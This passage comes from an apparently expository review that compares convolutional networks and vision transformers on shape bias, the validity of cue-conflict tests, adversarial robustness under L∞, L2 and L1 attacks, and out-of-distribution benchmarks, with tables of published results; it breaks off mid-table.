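Vishniakov and colleagues avoided several of these problems with their supervised ConvNeXt and ViT, which both score 85.5%. They also compared a pair trained with CLIP, which trains a model to match images with their captions. A CLIP model can classify a photograph without training on ImageNet's labels, by picking the category name that fits best. In this way, the CLIP ConvNeXt reached 66.3% and the CLIP ViT 67.0%.

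The ViT had the higher shape bias in both pairs. The supervised gap was 6.5 points, but the CLIP gap was only half a point. Vishniakov and colleagues also tested other sizes, with ImageNet accuracy given here in brackets:

| Training and size | ConvNeXt shape bias | ViT shape bias | ViT minus ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 31.6% (84.6%) | 35.0% (83.1%) | +3.4 |
| Supervised, base | 33.3% (85.5%) | 39.8% (85.5%) | +6.5 |
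| Supervised, large | 39.8% (86.6%) | 51.3% (87.0%) | +11.5 |
| Supervised, huge | 41.3% (87.0%) | 57.1% (87.2%) | +15.8 |
| CLIP, base | 45.9% (66.3%) | 46.4% (67.0%) | +0.5 |
| CLIP, large | 56.9% (75.2%) | 53.9% (74.8%) | −3.0 |
| CLIP, huge | 67.0% (78.6%) | 58.5% (77.3%) | −8.5 |

Size labels are not comparable across the two architectures, since the huge ViT has 632 million parameters and the huge ConvNeXt has 350 million. The best-matched pair among the larger supervised models is the huge ConvNeXt and the large ViT, which has 304 million parameters. Both score 87.0% on ImageNet and need about 61 billion operations per image, but the ViT's shape bias is 10 points higher.

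The ViT has the stronger shape bias at every size with supervised training, but ConvNeXt has the stronger shape bias at the two larger sizes with CLIP training. Even the direction of architecture's effect depends on the training method, so it is hard to state a single effect. The gap also widened with scale in both groups, in opposite directions, whereas the convergence view would predict that it shrinks. These results come from single released models, so the variation between seeds is unknown. The supervised ViTs and ConvNeXts also used different training recipes, and the larger CLIP models were trained on a bigger dataset than the base pair.

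Scale raises shape bias in both architectures. Vishniakov and colleagues cite a shape-bias score of 87% for a ViT with 22 billion parameters, not far below the human 95.9%. Without a CNN of comparable size and training, this score is weak evidence about the effect of architecture, but it shows that image models need not have a strong texture bias.

Other properties of the base pairs, including calibration, did not follow the same pattern as shape bias. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Vishniakov and colleagues grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by size. The supervised ConvNeXt had a smaller average gap than the supervised ViT (0.025 against 0.043), but under CLIP the ViT had a slightly smaller gap than the ConvNeXt (0.073 against 0.085). The earlier finding that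 ViTs are better calibrated than CNNs came from a comparison with older CNNs.

On a set of altered and unusual versions of ImageNet, the two architectures had similar average accuracy, but the supervised ConvNeXt, which had less shape bias, was much more dependable on enlarged images. It classified 68.5% of images correctly when they were magnified threefold, compared with 54.8% for the ViT.

### Does the test measure reliance on texture?

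All these comparisons assume that the cue-conflict test measures what it is meant to measure. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this on three grounds:

- Style transfer copies more than texture. The "texture" of a chair or a clock carries colour and pieces of outline with it, so a texture answer may really depend on local shape.
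- The transferred texture fills the background as well as the object. A CNN that adds up evidence from the whole image therefore receives more evidence for texture than for shape.
- The people in the original study answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

Burgert and colleagues also object to forcing a choice between cues, because a model may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues without needing it in ordinary images. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, using 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. They cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt global shape, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. Twenty people took the same test, this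 time choosing from written category names.

The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. On the originals, all the models listed scored between 93% and 95%.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94% | 62% | 87% |
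| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% | 93% |
| Swin | 92% | 71% | 91% |
| ViT trained with CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy on the shuffled squares. Shuffling leaves the texture intact, so a classifier that depended only on texture should do well. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and that the cue-conflict test counted some of this as texture.

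The training recipe made the largest difference here too. One of Wightman and colleagues' modern recipes raised the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept without local shape from 28% to 62%, close to the ViT's 64%. DeiT and Swin kept about ten points more, but they have over three times as many parameters as ResNet-50. EfficientNet, another widely used CNN, kept only 24% despite good training, so architecture or capacity may still matter.

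The 80% and the 28% are not directly comparable, because the researchers removed more of the shape than of the texture. By their own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling left about 18% of the shape. A stronger texture filter might have caused a larger loss, but it would also have damaged shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the squares meet. Many modern recipes train models on images with pasted-in rectangles, so some of the improvement may come from practice with such edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both the incomplete removal and the possible overlap with augmentation.

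Their experiments in other fields are less affected by these problems because they kept the architecture and basic training recipe fixed. ResNet-50s trained on ordinary photographs depended most on shape, those trained on satellite and aerial images depended far more on texture, and most of those trained on medical images depended heavily on colour. Much of a model's apparent bias therefore reflects which cues are informative in its training data.

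Another alternative to cue conflict gave results closer to the original findings. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, tested 43 classifiers on two altered versions of each image. One version smooths away texture, and the other breaks up shape by filling irregular cells with random pieces of the image. They divided each model's accuracy on each version by the average for all 43 models, then added the two results and calculated what share came from the version that keeps shape. This score correlated strongly with cue-conflict shape bias, and transformers again depended less on texture than CNNs did. But the CNNs varied widely. An older ResNet-101 scored 0.36, while a large ConvNeXt scored 0.56, which is on the shape side of the 0.5 midpoint.

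### Preference and sensitivity

Kim and colleagues raise a different problem, with the formula itself. Suppose one model identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, and another identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the second identifies each cue ten times as often. A model's score can also rise because it gets worse at recognising texture, even if it gets no better at recognising shape.

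Adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand deliberately altered images, raised one ResNet-50's cue-conflict shape bias from 22% to 74% but reduced its ability to recognise shape, by the measure described below.

The images are also hard to read. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both cues in cue-conflict images, they identified the shape 78% of the time and the texture 42%. CNNs choosing among all thousand ImageNet labels gave the correct shape label for 4% of the images and the correct texture label for 21%. Restricting the answers to the 16 test categories, as the standard score does, raised these figures to 20% and 30%. Many of the answers counted in that score were therefore not the model's first choice.

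Their replacement, called REFINED-BIAS, has 20 categories. Ten, such as hourglass, are easy to recognise by shape, and ten, such as strawberry, are easy to recognise by texture. For shape, the test shows white contours on a black background. For texture, it shows rearranged patches from inside the object. The score for each cue depends on the rank r of the correct label in the model's full list of answers:

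Sensitivity = average of 1/r over all test images

A correct label scores 1 if the model ranks it first, 1/2 if second, and 0.01 if hundredth. Shape and texture are scored separately, so a model can do well on both.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 76.1% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, one modern recipe | 80.1% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
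| ViT, small | 78.6% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| ViT, base | 79.0% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Swin, small | 82.9% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Swin, base | 83.1% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CMT, small | 83.3% | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| CMT, base | 84.5% | 0.89 | 0.62 |

Swin and CMT, which combines convolution with attention, are more sensitive to shape than plain ViTs. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the way both designs gather local detail before combining it across the image. This is plausible because an outline consists of local edges in a particular arrangement. But Swin and CMT are four to six points more accurate than the plain ViTs, and shape sensitivity generally rises with accuracy, so the comparison isn't matched for capability.

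Kim and colleagues do not compare their CNNs with their transformers, because the transformers were trained with heavier augmentation. The ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe is a fairer comparison for the ViTs. It is about a percentage point more accurate than they are and slightly more sensitive to shape. ResNet-50s trained with eight modern recipes had shape sensitivities between roughly 0.75 and 0.85, so the ViTs' advantage in shape sensitivity over the standard ResNet-50 need not come from attention.

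The conclusion for these eight models also depends heavily on the test. The recipes greatly improved the use of shape by one measure, but the models' cue-conflict shape bias was only 19% to 22%, the same as the standard ResNet-50's or slightly lower. Shape bias is a ratio, so it could easily miss the improvement because the recipes improved texture recognition too.

The clearest effect of architecture in these data comes from two CNNs with the same simple augmentation and similar accuracy. A BagNet limited to 17-by-17-pixel squares reached 58.7% on ImageNet, and AlexNet, whose features can depend on areas about ten times as wide, reached 56.5%. The BagNet scored 0.10 for shape sensitivity and 0.80 for texture sensitivity, while AlexNet scored 0.36 and 0.56. Among the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested, shape sensitivity rose with the width of the area that a feature can depend on (rank correlation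 0.94). When an architecture makes a cue hard to compute, matching accuracy does not remove the difference. However, most modern image models can combine information from the whole image, so their reliance on shape and texture depends much more on training.

REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. White contours on black look very different from photographs, so a training recipe with strong colour changes could raise the shape score merely by making the model more robust to unusual images. Kim and colleagues also validated the test partly by checking that models whose training was meant to encourage reliance on shape scored higher on shape preference. These models did score higher with the chosen categories, but the expected differences were not statistically significant with categories that lack a distinctive shape or texture.

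### What is left of the original claim

Several groups have measured shape biases of about 20% to 26% for a standard ResNet-50, which supports the basic observation that it usually gives the texture answer on cue-conflict images. The evidence does not support the stronger claim, made in later work, that CNNs are texture-biased by nature. The title of Burgert and colleagues' paper is aimed at this stronger claim. Geirhos and colleagues never made it, and their own experiment with stylized images was the first strong evidence against it.

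It is less clear whether a standard ResNet-50 relies on texture when it classifies ordinary photographs. The shuffling experiment makes a purely texture-based strategy very unlikely, but its results are compatible with a preference for small, local features of any kind. That preference would also lead the model to classify cue-conflict images by their texture. "Local bias" may be a better description than "texture bias", and it fits the BagNet results.

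The evidence supports the claim that transformers rely more on shape than CNNs only for plain ViTs with supervised training. In the closest matches, their shape bias is 6 to 10 points higher than that of CNNs with equal accuracy. Changing the training recipe shifted ResNet-50's shape bias by 11 to 18 points at equal accuracy, and among large models trained with CLIP, the CNNs had more shape bias than the ViTs. None of the studies trained enough copies of both architectures to check whether these differences exceed the variation in shape bias between random seeds.

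### Shape bias as evidence about alignment

Shape bias is a poor general measure of whether a model is safe or reliable, partly because shape is not always the right cue. A model that ignored colour in tissue samples or texture in satellite images would often perform worse. Which cues stay valid after deployment depends on the task.

Shape bias is also an unreliable guide to robustness. Geirhos and colleagues found that their shape-biased ResNet-50 withstood most image distortions better than the standard one, and suggested that shape was the reason. Morrison and colleagues also found that models with more shape bias were more robust. But Heinert and colleagues found that a higher shape bias does not necessarily bring more robustness. In their tests, the large ConvNeXt had a cue-conflict shape bias of 35% and kept 78% of its accuracy under distortion, while another CNN, RegNetY, had a shape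 bias of 46% and kept 71%. A model's performance with either cue removed predicted robustness better, which suggests that having several usable cues matters more than preferring shape, as humans do.

A higher shape bias also doesn't always make a model's mistakes more like people's. Tuli and colleagues compared which images people and models got wrong, after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. On this measure, the ViTs were closer to people than the ResNet was. The ResNet was closer on a finer measure that also counted what each object was mistaken for. When the researchers fine-tuned the ResNet with augmentation, its shape bias rose but its mistakes became less like people's.

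The score also measures a model's output, so it can miss what the model represents internally. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity inside a standard ResNet-50 and recovered the shape category of cue-conflict images 66% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. The network held a good deal of information about shape but used little of it in its answers. Naseer and colleagues built a small DeiT with two outputs, one trained to imitate a shape-biased CNN. The two outputs had shape biases of 39% and 47%.

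For alignment, the more useful part of this research is its method of separating cues that coincide in training, but researchers must know in advance which cues to separate.

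## Are vision transformers harder to fool than convolutional networks?

An attacker can attack a classifier without knowing which cues it uses, by searching for the small change to an image that most disturbs the output. This search will find whatever the model is sensitive to, including cues that no researcher thought to test. In 2021, several groups reported that vision transformers withstood such attacks better than CNNs, and researchers often attributed the difference to attention.

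### Limits on an attack, and training against it

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. An adversarial attack adds a change δ to these numbers. Researchers limit the size of δ so that the picture still shows the same thing to a person, and they measure its size with a norm:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single number. The usual limit on ImageNet is 4/255, or four of the 255 steps between zero and full brightness.
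- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with a usual limit of 2.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, with a usual limit of 75.

The L∞ limit allows a small change to every number in the image. The L2 limit would let an attacker change four numbers from 0 to 1 if the rest stayed the same, and the L1 limit would allow 75 such changes. Spread evenly over the image, an L2 change of 2 changes each number by only 1.3 brightness steps, well within the L∞ limit. L2 and L1 attacks therefore differ from L∞ attacks mainly in allowing concentrated changes.

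Adversarial training uses altered images in place of the originals. For a network f with parameters θ, it aims to solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, ε is the limit on the change, and L is the loss. The inner maximum is the highest loss that an allowed change to the image can cause, given the network's current parameters. The outer minimum means that training adjusts the parameters to reduce this worst-case loss. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so researchers approximate it with a short search for every image, typically one to three steps on ImageNet. Each step adds computation to training.

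Most studies train against L∞ changes only. Protection against one type of change may not carry over to another, so the more informative studies also test types of attack not used in training. Studies usually measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly under attack. Clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly without an attack.

### How the transformers' lead disappeared

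Bai and colleagues set out to check two earlier studies. Shao and colleagues had suggested that convolutions make a network easier to attack, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues had found that transformers with enough pretraining handled distorted and unusual images better than CNNs did.

With ordinary training, DeiT-S, the transformer in Bai and colleagues' matched pair, was slightly more robust than ResNet-50. Its robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, was 22.1%, compared with 17.8% for ResNet-50. But that test allowed each pixel value to change by at most 0.001 (the L∞ limit), about a quarter of one brightness step. At the usual limit of 4/255, both networks scored 0%.

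The two architectures should therefore be compared after adversarial training. ResNet-50 trailed the transformer by nine points until the researchers changed its activation function. CNNs normally use ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. Earlier work had found that this jump weakens adversarial training. Transformers use GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape.

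| After adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, L∞) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.5% | 35.5% |

This nine-point difference is an effect of architecture at nearly equal clean accuracy, but not of the choice between convolution and attention.

Other parts of the transformer's set-up did not help the CNN. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimizer and became unstable with its heavy augmentation. DeiT-S also did worse with the CNN's recipe, losing 6.6 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points of robust accuracy. Even with its own recipe, DeiT-S at first reached a robust accuracy of only about 4% under a fairly weak attack, because the combination of heavy augmentation and adversarial changes made the training images too hard to learn from. Increasing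 the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes through the data raised robust accuracy to 44%, so a study that used only the default settings would have greatly underestimated the transformer's robustness.

Patch attacks can change a small area of the image by any amount. In Bai and colleagues' test, which let patches cover up to 10% of the image, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, both without adversarial training. But DeiT-S, unlike ResNet-50, had trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. CutMix alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy under attack to 49.1%. Adding RandAugment, which applies random image alterations, raised it to 52.4%, with accuracy on unattacked images almost unchanged at 76.7%.

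These patch results also depend on the strength of the attack. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, ran a harder patch test on released versions of both networks. With ordinary training, ResNet-50 scored 1.2% and DeiT-S 0%, so neither the original 28-point gap nor the CNN's recovery shows that an ordinarily trained model is safe from patches. After adversarial training against L∞ changes, ResNet-50 scored 14.5% and DeiT-S 21.4%, which suggests the transformer may have an advantage against attacks it was not trained on.

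### Attacks unseen in training

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, retested Bai and colleagues' adversarially trained models. They found that matching the models on clean accuracy and L∞ robustness had hidden a much larger advantage for the transformer under L2 and L1 attacks. Under the L∞ attack, ResNet-50 scored 35.5% and the transformer, DeiT-S, scored 36.6%. Under an L2 attack, they scored 18.2% and 41.4%, and under an L1 attack, 3.9% and 21.8%.

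Croce and Hein had already looked for its source by giving ResNet-50 the features of ConvNeXt one at a time. They briefly trained each version adversarially against L∞ changes. The stem had the largest effect on robustness to L2 attacks, which the training had not included. The stem is the first part of the network and shrinks the image before the main layers process it. ResNet's stem applies overlapping 7-by-7 filters and pools the results, while the patch stem used in ViT and ConvNeXt cuts the image into separate squares.

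| ResNet-50 variant | Clean | L∞ (seen) | L2 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.7% | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| GELU | 61.8% | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| Patch stem | 61.4% | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| Patch stem and GELU | 64.4% | 33.4% | 37.6% |

The patch stem alone more than doubled L2 robustness and left clean and L∞ accuracy about the same. These figures come from 1,000 test images, so a robust accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The stem's effect is far larger than this error, but the effect of GELU alone is not.

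In a separate experiment with longer training, a ResNet-50 with a patch stem, GELU and a more efficient form of convolution scored 34.3% on the L2 attack. An ordinary ResNet-50 with GELU scored 19.2%, and DeiT-S scored 40.1%. Changes that involve no attention thus closed about 70% of the gap between the ordinary ResNet-50 and DeiT-S.

Croce and Hein suggest that the patch stem helps by reducing the number of dimensions the network works with. For a list of d numbers,

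‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

so the two norms can differ by a factor of up to √d. With a smaller d they are more nearly the same measure, and training against one should give more protection against the other. This is a conjecture, and small components elsewhere in the network can undo the benefit. The last step towards ConvNeXt added Layer Scale, a learned multiplier on the output of each block. It raised L∞ robustness from 36.5% to 37.9% but lowered L2 robustness from 36.7% to 29.5%.

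### A closer match between the two families

Singh and colleagues compared ConvNeXt-T (28.6 million parameters) with ViT-S (22.1 million), which need about the same number of operations per image. They also included an intermediate design, Isotropic ConvNeXt-S. Like a ViT, it cuts the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches and passes them through a series of identical blocks, but its blocks use convolution instead of attention.

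They trained each design once with its normal patch stem and once with a convolutional stem, which shrinks the image in several steps with small overlapping filters. All six models had ordinary training first, then 300 passes of adversarial training against L∞ changes, with heavy augmentation.

| Model | Stem | Clean | L∞ (seen) | L2 (unseen) | L1 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
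| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 69.0% | 44.2% | 36.6% | 14.9% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 70.2% | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.9% |
| ViT-S | Patch | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

With convolutional stems, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S have almost the same clean accuracy. ConvNeXt-T leads by 1.4 points on the seen attack, and ViT-S leads by 2.0 points on the unseen L2 attack. The test used 5,000 images, so the standard error of a difference between two models is about one point, or somewhat less because both models were tested on the same images. Variation between training runs adds to that uncertainty. Changing only the stem changes the L2 score by 10 to 13 points.

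The most direct evidence about attention comes from comparing isotropic ConvNeXt-S and ViT-S, the two models with 16-by-16 patch stems. They have nearly the same size, layout and clean accuracy, and differ mainly in that ConvNeXt-S uses convolution while ViT-S uses attention. Their robust accuracies are within a point of each other on all three attacks.

Croce and Hein improved robustness by replacing ResNet's convolutional stem with a patch stem. Their results don't necessarily conflict with the stem results above, because the newer convolutional stem differs from ResNet's. It uses smaller filters and has normalization and GELU between its layers. "Convolutional" is therefore too broad a description to predict the effect of even a network's first few layers. Singh and colleagues leave open why their stem helps so much against unseen attacks.

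The size of the stem's effect also depends on the training recipe. An earlier recipe used 50 passes of adversarial training from random parameters with light augmentation. There, the convolutional stem added 11.3 points to ConvNeXt-T's L2 score but only 3.7 to ViT-S's. When training started from an ordinary pretrained model, ConvNeXt-T scored 42.4% with either stem. Heavy augmentation then lowered the patch-stem version's L2 score and raised the convolutional-stem version's, which reopened the gap.

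The pretraining also differed slightly. No pretrained models with convolutional stems existed, so the researchers attached new stems to existing models and gave them 100 more passes of ordinary training. This extra training cannot explain the stem's effect in the runs that started from random parameters, but it may have contributed to the scores in the table.

Against L∞ attacks, the type used in training, the training recipe affected robustness more than the stem or the architecture family did. Switching from the basic recipe to the final one raised robustness from 37.1% to 48.6% for ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem, and from 31.8% to 44.0% for ViT-S.

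### Larger models and pretrained backbones

The pattern changes in larger models. Singh and colleagues also trained ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, with 87 to 89 million parameters each, for 50 passes. There the convolutional stem added only about 2 points to either model's L2 score, while ViT-B scored about 4 points higher than ConvNeXt-B with either stem. After 250 passes with convolutional stems, the two were again close in clean accuracy, but their strengths differed:

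| Model | Clean | L∞ (seen) | L2 (unseen) | L1 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 75.9% | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that neither family is more robust overall, since ConvNeXt does better against the attack it was trained on and ViT generalises better to others. ViT's leads of 7 points on L2 attacks and 9 points on L1 attacks are too large to dismiss as sampling error. Attention may explain these leads at this size, but the two designs also differ in layout, and Singh and colleagues did not train a large isotropic ConvNeXt, which could have separated the two explanations.

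Few developers train image models from scratch, so the practical choice is often which pretrained model, or backbone, to adapt. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 backbones that use convolution, attention or both. It fine-tunes each one with two kinds of adversarial training on six small datasets, including photographs of flowers, cars and aircraft. It then tests the fine-tuned models on clean images, L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, and ordinary distortions such as blur and noise.

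With full fine-tuning, a CNN was the best model on all six datasets. A ConvNeXt-B pretrained on the larger, 22,000-category version of ImageNet did best overall, with an average accuracy of 66% over the 30 combinations of dataset and test. A CoAtNet-2, which mixes convolution and attention, came second with 62%. Among the smallest models, with 5 to 10 million parameters, a mixed design did best.

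The comparison between architecture families is weaker than it looks from the number of backbones. ConvNeXt-B was the only convolutional architecture in the largest size class, so the CNN win there comes from one design with several kinds of pretraining. The models had 5 to 90 million parameters, and the datasets were deliberately small. Each backbone also got the same amount of compute for finding good settings, so those that take more compute to train got fewer trials.

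The loss function also affected the ranking. CNNs and mixed designs gained most from TRADES, a loss that penalises a model when its output for an altered image differs from its output for the original. Attention-based models did about equally well with TRADES and with standard adversarial training. When the researchers allowed only five passes of fine-tuning, or trained only the final layer, the top three backbones had all been adversarially pretrained.

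*A Guide to Robust Generalization* measures how closely a model's rank on one type of change predicts its rank on another. The average correlation was 0.87 among mixed designs, 0.82 among attention-based ones and 0.74 among CNNs. The best CNNs scored highest overall, but a CNN's good score on one type of change is a less reliable guide to its scores on the others. This is in line with the weaker generalisation of ConvNeXt-B to unseen attacks.

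### Photographs that nobody has tampered with

Deployed systems receive unusual images more often than images designed to fool them. The common tests of performance on unusual images all use ImageNet's categories. ImageNet-A contains difficult real photographs, ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. ImageNet-C adds distortions such as noise and blur, and its results are usually reported as an error score, where lower is better. Stylized-ImageNet replaces textures, as in the shape-bias experiments.

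Bai and colleagues found a clear lead for the transformer on these tests, and a better recipe for the CNN reduced it without removing it:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |
| ResNet-101, 300 passes | 80.2% | 17.6% | 45.8 | 11.9% |
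| DeiT-S, 300 passes | 79.9% | 19.2% | 42.8 | 15.1% |

On ImageNet-A, the transformer's lead shrinks from 9.0 points to 5.9 with the best recipe, and to 1.6 in the longer runs, where a ResNet-101 with twice as many parameters as DeiT-S matches its accuracy. The 9.0-point figure probably also overstates the difference because ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, which puts that network at a disadvantage. But the transformer also kept its lead on the other two tests in the longer runs.

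To find out whether the lead came from training or architecture, the researchers used distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's outputs. The transformer, DeiT-S, kept its advantage on ImageNet-A whether it was the teacher or the student. A ResNet-50 taught by DeiT-S almost matched its teacher's ImageNet accuracy but scored only 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S taught by a ResNet-50 scored 10.9%, far above its teacher's 4.5%.

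Bai and colleagues concluded that the transformer's attention-based design was responsible. Their hybrid network, which combined the first part of a small ResNet with a small DeiT, beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A. This is modest support for their conclusion, and a transformer block contains more than attention. Distillation shows that something in the architecture matters, but not which part.

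### The parts of a transformer that help

A follow-up involving two of the same researchers, *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022), came to the opposite conclusion about attention. The team trained CNNs that needed about as much computation as DeiT-S, using the standard 300-pass DeiT recipe. They then added transformer features other than attention: a patch stem, much larger filters, and fewer activation and normalization layers. The last three rows of the table show one of their four CNN designs.

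| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 51.2 | 39.2% | 27.7% | 9.9% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% | 16.2% |
| CNN with updated blocks | 79.6% | 49.0 | 42.5% | 29.5% | 12.1% |
| + patch stem (16 by 16 pixels) | 78.0% | 43.8 | 43.8% | 30.6% | 16.2% |
| + 11-by-11 filters, fewer activation and normalization layers | 79.9% | 41.6 | 46.0% | 32.8% | 19.3% |

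The final CNN, which uses no attention, matches DeiT-S in ImageNet accuracy and does better on all four shifted tests. The patch stem accounts for much of the improvement on distorted and stylized images but lowers ordinary accuracy by 1.6 points. Larger filters let each layer combine information from a wider area, as attention does, but the gains level off once the filters become very large.

Wang and colleagues repeated experiments with three random seeds, a check most comparisons of this kind lack, and saw only small variation. The main weakness is that they chose the best positions for the CNN's activation and normalization layers by looking at results on the same benchmarks used in the comparison. A bad position could lower the CNN's ImageNet accuracy by about ten points, and they did not tune DeiT-S in the same way. They also left out ImageNet-A, where the transformer's lead had been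 largest.

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, tested more modern networks on ImageNet-A. They criticise Bai and colleagues for weakening the transformer, DeiT, to make the training recipes more alike, by cutting its training from 300 passes to 100 and removing some of its augmentation. They instead used released models, each trained with the recipe its developers had chosen. All the models in the table were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet.

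| Model | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L (CNN) | 196 million | 86.3% | 58.2% | 64.6% | 50.1% |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 195 million | 85.8% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 48.9% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 87 million | 84.7% | 49.7% | 59.6% | 45.1% |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 304 million | 84.4% | 47.1% | 61.5% | 46.0% |

ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are close in size and accuracy. They differ by at most 1.3 points on the shifted tests, and each is ahead on some. Pinto and colleagues find no clear winner, and Vishniakov and colleagues likewise found similar averages for their ConvNeXt and ViT. Because the training recipes differ, the result does not isolate the effect of architecture, but it does show that convolutional networks can be as robust as the best transformers of the time.

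Preparing the test images differently can change a network's scores a great deal. One large ResNet variant scored 77.9% on ImageNet and 24.1% on ImageNet-A with the standard preparation, but 83.6% and 46.7% with another. A difference of a few points between networks from separate studies is therefore weak evidence that one is harder to fool.

Rahman and Lee (2023) surveyed 58 networks in *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model* and found that the top-ranked architecture depended on the test. A transformer ranked first on ImageNet-A, while a CNN, EfficientNetV2, ranked first on ImageNet-Sketch. Rahman and Lee trained only some of the networks themselves, and ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 88%. Since models that are more accurate on ordinary images also tend to do better on shifted ones, the survey provides little evidence about the effect of architecture at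 equal capability.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar objects

Pinto and colleagues also tested whether attention protects a model from learning a shortcut. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph so that either half was enough to determine the label. For example, every 0 appeared with a car and every 1 with a truck. Like the worked example, this setup has two matching features, but here one is visually much simpler than the other.

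After fine-tuning, all 13 networks perfectly classified images containing both a photograph and a digit. Randomly replacing the photographs left accuracy between 96% and 100%, but replacing the digits reduced it to between 48% and 53%, about chance. CNNs and transformers had both learned the digit and largely ignored the photograph. This fits the idea that architectures share a preference for simple solutions, in this case a shortcut.

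In another test, the researchers swapped the background of each photograph. Networks lost more accuracy when the new background came from a different category than when it came from the same one, and the difference measures how much they depend on backgrounds. It was 2.9 to 3.6 points for ConvNeXt models, which are modern CNNs, 4.0 to 4.5 for the ViT and Swin transformers, and 4.5 to 7.0 for the older ResNet variants. ConvNeXt models therefore differed more from the older CNNs than from the transformers.

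Transformers also had a reputation for being good at detecting objects that belong to none of their training categories. Part of that reputation came from the choice of metric. On one common measure, which depends on the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar images in the test, ViT-L scored 64.6 and a small ResNet variant 23.3. When Pinto and colleagues used equal numbers of each, the scores became 88.9 and 60.1. On a measure that does not depend on the ratio, the best CNN scored 90.0 and the best transformer 90.6.

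### Vision models without attention or ordinary convolution

State-space models provide a further test because they combine information from distant parts of an image differently. VMamba scans the patches of an image in four directions and carries information along each path. MambaVision mixes Mamba layers with attention. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) compared both with ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT. The table shows the smallest and largest versions of four designs. Its last column gives accuracy under a weak, single-step L∞ attack for models that were not adversarially trained.

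| Model | ImageNet | Average of four shifted test sets | Weak attack |
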